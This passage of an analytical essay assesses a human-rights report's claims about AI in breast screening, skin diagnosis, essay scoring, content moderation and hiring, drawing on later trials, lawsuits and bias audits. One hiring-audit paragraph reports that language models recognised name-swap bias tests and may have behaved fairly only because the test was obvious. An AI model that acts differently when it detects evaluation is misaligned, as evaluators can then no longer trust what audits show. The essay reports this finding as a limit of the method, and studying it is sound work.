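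### Breast screening and radiologists' jobs

The Swedish MASAI trial, whose full results appeared in January 2026, comes much closer to what the report's method requires. It compared similar screening programs with and without AI. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram.

The researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. ecancer, a cancer news site, describes this as a 12% reduction. That claim is too strong, because the statistical range in epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) runs from 35% fewer cancers to 18% more. The trial does show that screening with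 AI was not meaningfully worse by this measure. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, without more false alarms. This is good evidence for the right to health but only suggestive for the right to life, since the researchers counted cancers and not deaths.

Raso and colleagues wrote that AI was already putting medical students off radiology, "where AI systems routinely outperform humans". Their source is an article whose title says that AI won't replace radiologists. They left the risk to jobs out of the chart, which rates the effect on work as purely positive. The Swedish researchers describe a shortage of staff. AJMC, a US healthcare publication, quotes their lead author, Jessie Gommers, as hoping that AI would ease "the substantial pressure on radiologists' workloads". This remark is about workloads rather than the number of jobs, but it doesn't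 fit the idea that AI is putting radiologists out of work.

### Accuracy for whom?

A diagnostic system can be accurate on average and still work badly for some patients. Yet the diagnosis chart has no rating for freedom from discrimination, and the text mentions discrimination only as a possible result of misusing health data. The report doesn't discuss the possibility that the diagnosis itself might be less accurate for some groups.

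AI systems that diagnose skin cancer are less accurate on darker skin. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, combined results from 18 studies. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Random guessing would score 0.5. The systems scored 0.89 on lighter skin and 0.82 on darker skin. They also did worse with smartphone pictures (0.81) than in specialist clinics (0.90), which weakens the hope that AI will help people who can't see a specialist.

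In the six studies with enough detail, the systems caught 91% of cancers but cleared only 64% of harmless lesions. If 1,000 people photographed a mole and 20 had cancer, the system would find 18 of the cancers and wrongly flag about 353 healthy people. Tjiu and Lu conclude that such systems should not yet diagnose anyone on their own.

The size of the racial gap is less certain than its existence. Few studies report accuracy by skin type, and according to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, apparent differences may also come from the kind of lesion, its place on the body or how the picture was taken. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* describes repeated findings that systems reading chest X-rays also miss disease more often in some groups, and that the gap is sometimes wider for Black women.

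Older language models, at least, have a similar weakness. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* summarizes a test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 images, in which the model was significantly less accurate at identifying melanoma in darker skin. OpenAI released that model in 2024 and has replaced it several times since, so the result is a poor guide to current models' abilities.

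In the eye trial, by contrast, Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on accuracy. However, their accuracy analysis excluded about 13% of Black participants, compared with 6% of white participants, because either the photographs or the expert grading was inadequate. The researchers called this racial difference insignificant, but a simple comparison of the two shares suggests it is unlikely to be due to chance. Cataracts may explain some of the difference, since they were far more common among the people excluded.

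Omitting the rating was therefore a mistake. By the report's own standards, the rating should have been mixed or indeterminate. AI might still improve care for patients with darker skin who would otherwise see no dermatologist, but they would gain less than other patients.

### Teaching a machine to grade

Essay-scoring systems learn from essays that human experts have graded. The software finds features that tend to go with high marks and uses them to score new essays, which it can do without understanding what it is grading.

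In 2018 the GMAT, a business school entrance exam, had a machine and a human expert grade each essay separately. If their scores differed by more than one point, a second human resolved the difference.

Researchers usually judge an essay-scoring machine by how well it agrees with human graders, who may be rewarding the wrong things. Medical tests can avoid this weakness because a biopsy can prove a dermatologist wrong, but essays offer no comparable way to check a grader. Raso and colleagues cite a study of one standardized test in which an essay's length alone predicted the human score 90% of the time. A machine that only counted words would have looked like an excellent judge of writing. The GMAT's safeguard wouldn't catch this problem if the human and the machine both gave long essays higher scores.

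Les Perelman of MIT and his team exposed the weakness with a program called BABEL, which writes a nonsense essay from any three words a user types in. Several grading systems routinely gave these essays near-perfect scores. Ordinary tests of agreement would miss this flaw, because few students hand in fluent nonsense. Another of the report's examples is weaker. The report says that an automated system graded a famous essay by the linguist Noam Chomsky as only "fair", but the title of the web page it cites describes grammar checks on parts of the essay.

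### Why the authors still expected gains

Hilligoss and her colleagues were thinking mainly of students who get almost no feedback on their writing. A grading program is a poor substitute for a good teacher, but it may be a real help to students who would otherwise get no feedback, and the report argues that most students worldwide are closer to that situation. Students could practice more, and teachers could spend their time on ideas instead of punctuation. The report gives a positive rating for living standards because better writing should lead to better jobs.

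This is a fair use of the baseline, but the evidence is indirect. The report says that even rudimentary grammar checkers have "powerful effects" on writing, and assumes that more advanced systems will too. The study it cites is, according to its title, about word processing programs and weaker writers. The report also warns that students will write for the machine by concentrating on length and form, and this concern applies to feedback as much as to exams.

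Hilligoss and colleagues rate the effect of automated essay scoring on expression as mixed. People who write better can express themselves better, but a student may not want to put something personal or controversial into a database. They fear the same chilling effect in lending.

### Rescoring in Texas and Massachusetts

In December 2023, Texas began using a scoring engine for written answers on its state exams, known as STAAR. The engine scores every answer first, and at least 25% then go to human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency. The agency says that grading everything by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

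Schools soon began to dispute the scores. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports 2,758 requests to rescore reading answers in spring 2024, 21,620 a year later and 64,489 in spring 2026. Human scorers reviewed the 2026 requests and raised more than 13,300 scores, about a fifth of those disputed. The year before, 35% of the 5,420 tests resubmitted in Dallas received higher scores, according to *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (Longview News-Journal, 2025).

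These numbers can't give the machine's error rate, because schools choose which answers to dispute. Schools pay $50 if the score doesn't rise (The Texas Tribune, 2024), so they have good reason to send only answers that look scored too low. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that scores changed on less than 0.5% of all written reading answers. That isn't an error rate either, since nobody disputed most of the others.

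Computers had given 58% of the scores that were later raised, and humans had given 42%. If humans grade only about a quarter of all answers, they accounted for more than their share of the corrections. This doesn't prove that they are worse graders, because the engine sends them the unusual answers. But it makes it hard to blame the whole dispute on automation, as does a separate correction in September 2026, when Texas gave about 27,200 students extra credit for short typed answers. The engine had graded none of those answers, according to Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*.

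A clearer machine failure occurred in Massachusetts in 2025, when a technical fault led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, as *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports. Humans were checking 10% of the essays, but it was a teacher in Lowell who noticed that some students' marks didn't match their work. One essay had received zero out of seven, and a district official who reread it gave it six.

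In both states, people could get a wrong score corrected, so the old remedy remained available with the new technology. But it depends heavily on someone checking the essays, and a student whose school never does keeps the wrong score.

### Can a machine tell whether an essay makes sense?

Raso and colleagues wrote that machines would be unable to judge the validity of an essay "at least for the foreseeable future", but language models can now follow an argument, check its claims against sources and explain where the reasoning fails. They make mistakes, but they should be able to tell an examiner whether a BABEL essay makes sense.

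The old criticism may still apply to the exams themselves. Texas officials stress that their engine is not generative AI like ChatGPT, so students there may not benefit from what newer models can do. EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader's Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026) reports on an alternative from CoGrader, one of the companies offering them. CoGrader says its AI grader came within one point of the official Texas score on 98.3% of 1,764 answers. The company ran the study itself, and the result again measures agreement, not understanding. The one-point allowance is also generous for short questions, because a grader that gave one point to every answer on a two-point question would always be within it.

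### Students who are learning English

The essay chart has no rating for discrimination either. The text treats bias mainly as a human failing that machines could remove, since software has no relationship with the student and no reaction to the student's opinions. But the software learns from essays graded by humans, so it can pick up their prejudices, like any system trained on biased records.

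The nearest evidence comes from a Texas test for students learning English, and much of it concerns speech. Teachers assessed these students in person until 2018, when the state moved the speaking test to a computer and had software score the recordings. The Texas Tribune found that the share of older students with the top speaking score fell from about half to about 10%. Edith Treviño, a consultant who prepares students for the test, worries that the software penalizes fluent speakers who have an accent or mix in words from another language.

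The state says scores often shift when everyone faces the same standard. This is plausible, because teachers may have been generous to students they knew. But Texas changed the test and the scorer at the same time, so we can't tell from the drop which was responsible. To find out, the state would need to have humans and the software score the same recordings and essays, then compare the gap between human and software scores across students with different first languages.

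## Content moderation and hiring: evidence from incidents and experiments on human bias

*Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* cites no study that tested machines and experts on the same cases in content moderation or hiring, as researchers had done for diagnosis and essay scoring. Its evidence is mostly of human failure, from a few embarrassing decisions at Facebook and some careful experiments on recruiters. Such evidence can show that machines have plenty of room to do better than people, but not that they do. This is why the report lists the effect on discrimination as indeterminate in both cases.

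### Moderation before AI

Until shortly before 2018, platforms relied mainly on users to flag posts. Human reviewers then compared each flagged post with the company's guidelines, which had a public version and a more detailed internal one. The largest platforms each employed thousands, if not tens of thousands, of reviewers. Their mistakes affect people's rights, because removing a lawful post silences the person who wrote it and leaving up a call to violence endangers its targets.

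Hilligoss and colleagues illustrate the baseline with incidents at Facebook. Under its nudity policy, the company removed pictures of women breastfeeding and the "napalm girl" photograph from the Vietnam War, but relented both times after public pressure. Facebook also let a US congressman say that all radicalized Muslims should be "hunted" or "killed", but banned Black Lives Matter activists from saying that all white people are racist. The authors concede that these anecdotes don't necessarily show a wider pattern.

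The reviewers may not have misapplied the rules in any of these cases. A ban on nudity, read literally, covers the napalm photograph, and the title of the ProPublica article behind the last example blames Facebook's "secret censorship rules". A machine that applied the same rules perfectly would have made the same decisions, so automation would not have removed Facebook's need for better rules.

### How a filter's mistakes add up

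Platforms faced large penalties under new laws if they didn't remove illegal content promptly, so they were investing in AI. Most systems only flagged suspicious posts for a human to check, but some removed material automatically, mainly for copyright infringement.

The language systems of 2018 worked only on the kind of content they had learned from. Given thousands of posts that people had labeled racist or harmless, a system learned which words and phrases separated the two. It learned nothing about threats of violence, so it couldn't find them. If the examples came from blogs, it might also miss racism in tweets, because people write differently on Twitter. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, was among those who doubted that AI could replace human reviewers yet.

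Hilligoss and colleagues conclude that these systems made more errors than people, but they give no error rate for either. The number of posts a system checks matters at least as much as its error rate. Suppose users publish a million posts, of which 10,000 break the rules. Users flag 5,000 of the rule-breaking posts and 5,000 harmless ones. Human reviewers and an automatic filter each judge both kinds of post correctly 95% of the time.

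| | Users flag, people decide | Filter decides alone | Filter flags, people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts people must read | 10,000 | 0 | 59,000 |
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 4,750 | 9,500 | 9,025 |
| Permitted posts removed | 250 | 49,500 | 2,475 |

(The last column assumes that people and the filter make their mistakes independently.)

The filter finds twice as many bad posts as the old system but removes about 200 times as many permitted ones. It is no less accurate than the reviewers, but it checks every post and almost all of them are harmless, so 84% of its removals are mistakes. The authors' concern about expression therefore doesn't depend on machines being worse than people. However, it applies mostly to filters that remove posts without human review, and few filters did that in 2018.

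Language models have since overcome the narrowness of those systems. A current model can read a post in context and check it against a written policy that covers racism, violence and nudity together. This should reduce mistakes, but even a filter that was right 99% of the time could be wrong in half of its removals. If 10,000 posts in a million broke the policy, it would remove 9,900 of them and 9,900 permitted posts.

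### The verdicts on moderation

The report's negative rating for expression also reflects how few ways people had to challenge a wrong removal. Facebook announced only in April 2018 that it was creating a system for appeals. People whose posts were removed by human reviewers faced the same problem, so it predates automation, but automation would leave many more people in need of a remedy. Hilligoss and her colleagues add that the rating could become positive if later systems made fewer errors than the existing process.

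Hilligoss and colleagues expect AI to benefit personal security because it can find material that incites terrorism or hatred and violence against vulnerable groups. The evidence is best for child sexual abuse images, which automated systems detect with a low error rate, and some terrorist content also follows consistent patterns. Hate speech is a poor fit for this list, since they call it fast-changing and subjective. They cite a news article for the comparison, and its title includes the warning that Facebook's numbers "have holes".

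The authors leave the effect on discrimination open. Gentelet and Mizrahi, who cite the report on AI and human rights in general, are more pessimistic about moderation. They write that algorithms meant to regulate online speech censor content about religion and sexual diversity. They rely on another 2018 source, so this is further evidence about the older systems, not their replacements.

The last judgment concerns the human reviewers, who are disproportionately women. They suffer from depression, anxiety, burnout, sleep problems and post-traumatic stress at what Hilligoss and colleagues call "extraordinary rates". AI "could well" lighten the burden, depending on how a platform uses it. In the example above, a filter that flags posts for people to check sends reviewers 9,500 rule-breaking posts, compared with 5,000 when users did the flagging. The filter reduces reviewers' exposure only if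 it decides alone, which also does the most damage to expression. Reviewers and users can both benefit where machines are very reliable, as with child abuse images. Hilligoss and colleagues don't mention that some reviewers would then lose their jobs, although they raise job losses in the diagnosis case.

### Experiments on recruiters

Hiring also involved software before AI. Applicant tracking systems filtered applications by criteria such as keywords and years of experience, and then people interviewed a shortlist. In the authors' view, the final choice often came down to pedigree and gut instinct.

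The best evidence in either case comes from experiments on these people. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés and varied the names. Applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, report this difference as about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%, or roughly three extra callbacks per 100 résumés. Raso and colleagues write that research has shown the 50% gap "repeatedly", but they cite only this experiment. Gao and colleagues also summarize a later study that used about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a smaller gap of 1.6 points.

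Another experiment in the report used the same method and found that women whose résumés listed a leadership role in an LGBTQ student organization received 30% fewer callbacks than women with otherwise identical résumés.

In a third experiment, people chose whom to hire for an arithmetic task, and women were half as likely as men to get the job, even when they were better at it. The men tended to exaggerate their performance and the women to understate theirs. A machine that relied on what candidates said about themselves could make the same mistake. An employer could avoid it without AI by giving candidates an arithmetic test.

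### Word associations and vendors' claims

The report's main evidence of bias in machines comes from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), a study of a word embedding built from Google News articles. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers (300 in this case), and words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting those for "woman" from those for "queen". In the Google News embedding, the same arithmetic matched "man" and "computer programmer" with "woman" and "homemaker".

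Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrate the potential harm with an imagined search for computer science students, in which two web pages differ only in the names John and Mary. The embedding places computing terms closer to male names, so the search engine ranks John's page first. A résumé screener could make the same error, but the study did not test a hiring system. The researchers also significantly reduced the bias by adjusting the embedding so that a gender-neutral word such as "nurse" was equally close to "he" and "she". The embedding stayed useful for other tasks. Raso and colleagues do not mention this remedy.

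The programmer example may also exaggerate the problem. Programs that solve these analogies usually can't give a word from the question as the answer, so they can't return "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot argue in *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019) that analogies are a poor test and have given a distorted picture of bias in embeddings, though they agree that the bias is real.

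The report offers little evidence of benefits beyond vendors' claims. One vendor, Koru, said that its predictions of who would succeed reduced bias. Applied and Pymetrics combined methods such as anonymous applications, skills tests and brain games. Raso and colleagues call these methods promising but warn that the results depend on the data and algorithms. Pymetrics has since been mentioned in a lawsuit against Workday, a large maker of recruitment software. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the plaintiff alleges that Workday's tools integrate Pymetrics and learn only from a company's current employees, which would favor applicants who resemble them. No court has ruled on whether this is true.

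Hilligoss and her colleagues conclude from this mixture of incidents and experiments that AI will probably reproduce existing bias unless its designers intervene. But their method compares AI's effects with a baseline of existing conditions, and a machine exactly as biased as the recruiters it replaces leaves that baseline unchanged. Their better argument is that AI repeats bias "at scale". An applicant who meets one prejudiced recruiter can try another company, but that won't help if both companies use the same biased system.

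### A separate model for each group

One technical proposal in the report is to fit a different model to each group of applicants. Suppose career gaps predict poor performance among a company's men but not among its women, many of whom took time off to raise children. A model trained on a mostly male workforce would mark everyone down for a gap. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, would give women their own model, which could ignore gaps. They construct an extreme case in which the same trait predicts success in the majority and failure in the minority. The most accurate single model of a simple type is then right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority.

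The company must still decide how the separate models fit together. It writes a formula that penalizes wrong decisions and differences between groups, such as unequal selection rates, and the program finds the combination of models with the lowest total penalty. Writing the formula makes the company state which fairness measures it cares about, though the conflict between them remains. If a group is too small to learn from, the program can also draw on data about the other groups.

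Dwork and colleagues tried the method on 47 public datasets. They had no information about race or sex, so they used the first yes-or-no column in each dataset as a substitute. Accuracy improved on many datasets and fell on far fewer. These results are encouraging about the mathematics, but they don't show how the method would perform in hiring.

This approach would require an employer to judge applicants differently because of their sex or race, which discrimination law often forbids. Dwork and colleagues themselves warn that this is illegal for hiring in some places. They add that a badly chosen formula could be used to discriminate, and that it is unclear how finely to divide people, such as whether a Black woman's application should go to the model for women, the one for Black applicants, or a third one. Raso and colleagues also note the legal problem and place more hope in regular audits.

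### Pay, expression and association

The report rates AI's effect on equal pay as indeterminate. Its evidence is that men receive higher starting offers than women for the same job, which again concerns the baseline. According to the chart, AI could narrow or widen the gap, but the text never explains how.

The ratings for expression and association are negative. Hilligoss and colleagues argue that AI is more likely than a recruiter to discover an applicant's associations, and they predict the same chilling effect as in lending. The LGBTQ experiment gives this some support, because it shows that recruiters already penalize people for an association they can see. Software that searches social media could find associations that an applicant left off the résumé. But software can also hide such details from recruiters, as anonymous applications do. Hilligoss and colleagues also have no evidence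 that applicants are giving up their groups or opinions.

### Later tests of AI screeners

Within weeks of the report's publication, news broke that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that showed bias against women. Saslow and Lorenz cited the tool the next year as an example of how AI harms marginalized groups. The report had lacked a case like this, in which a company's own hiring system had copied a human bias.

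Gao and colleagues ran the résumé experiment on 14 language models. They asked each model whether to advance invented applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or white. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favored white names by 2.12 points, more than the 1.6-point gap among human recruiters. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the later models also favored women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no clear gap by race or sex.

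The report therefore correctly predicted the bias of the oldest model, but not the direction of bias in later ones. A preference for Black or female applicants is still discrimination, so these results don't justify a uniformly positive rating. But they show that developers can greatly change a model's bias in a few years, which is much harder to do with recruiters.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less bias in five newer models. They tested the models' ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage, and no difference by race remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring rankings, the advantage of being listed first was about as large as any effect of race.

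Vohra and Ravikiran also found a weakness in this kind of test. When the models ranked four applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races, they always declared a tie and nearly always recognized the request as a test of bias. A model might behave well only because the test is obvious. To disguise the comparison, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of different quality, and the models then rarely mentioned unprompted that it was a bias test.

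Both studies are limited because they signaled race only through names and tested general language models with short instructions, not the products employers buy.

### Workday in court

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 over its hiring software. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that every employer turned him down, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Some rejections allegedly came within hours. Other applicants have since joined the lawsuit, and the plaintiffs allege that the software disadvantages people by race, sex, age and disability.

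One of their claims is that the software can treat a gap in someone's work history as a sign of illness. Judge Rita Lin let that claim go forward in June 2026, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026). An audit that changed only the names would not detect this problem. Workday denies discriminating and says its tools consider only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

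The same ruling allows the applicants to argue that Workday is directly liable under California law for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). If this reasoning stands, a vendor won't be able to leave all the responsibility to the employers who use its software.

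Whether the software discriminates is still unknown. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the applicants' expert did not analyze age because the data did not include applicants' ages. Workday made these arguments in two November 2026 filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes.

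Workday also makes a comparison much like the one the report's method requires. It says the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence because most applications fail anyway. BIN 1230 lists 356 million applications and 27 million offers for 2024, or about 13 applications per offer. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at each set of employers.

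Raso and colleagues asked whether bodies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that handles job discrimination, could cope with AI hiring. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact when enforcing civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private applicants can still bring disparate impact claims, as Mobley has, but many don't know that an employer used AI on their application. Lin will hear arguments on March 9, 2027 about whether the Workday applicants can continue as a group. If they can't, each would have to sue separately and would still need expensive expert evidence.
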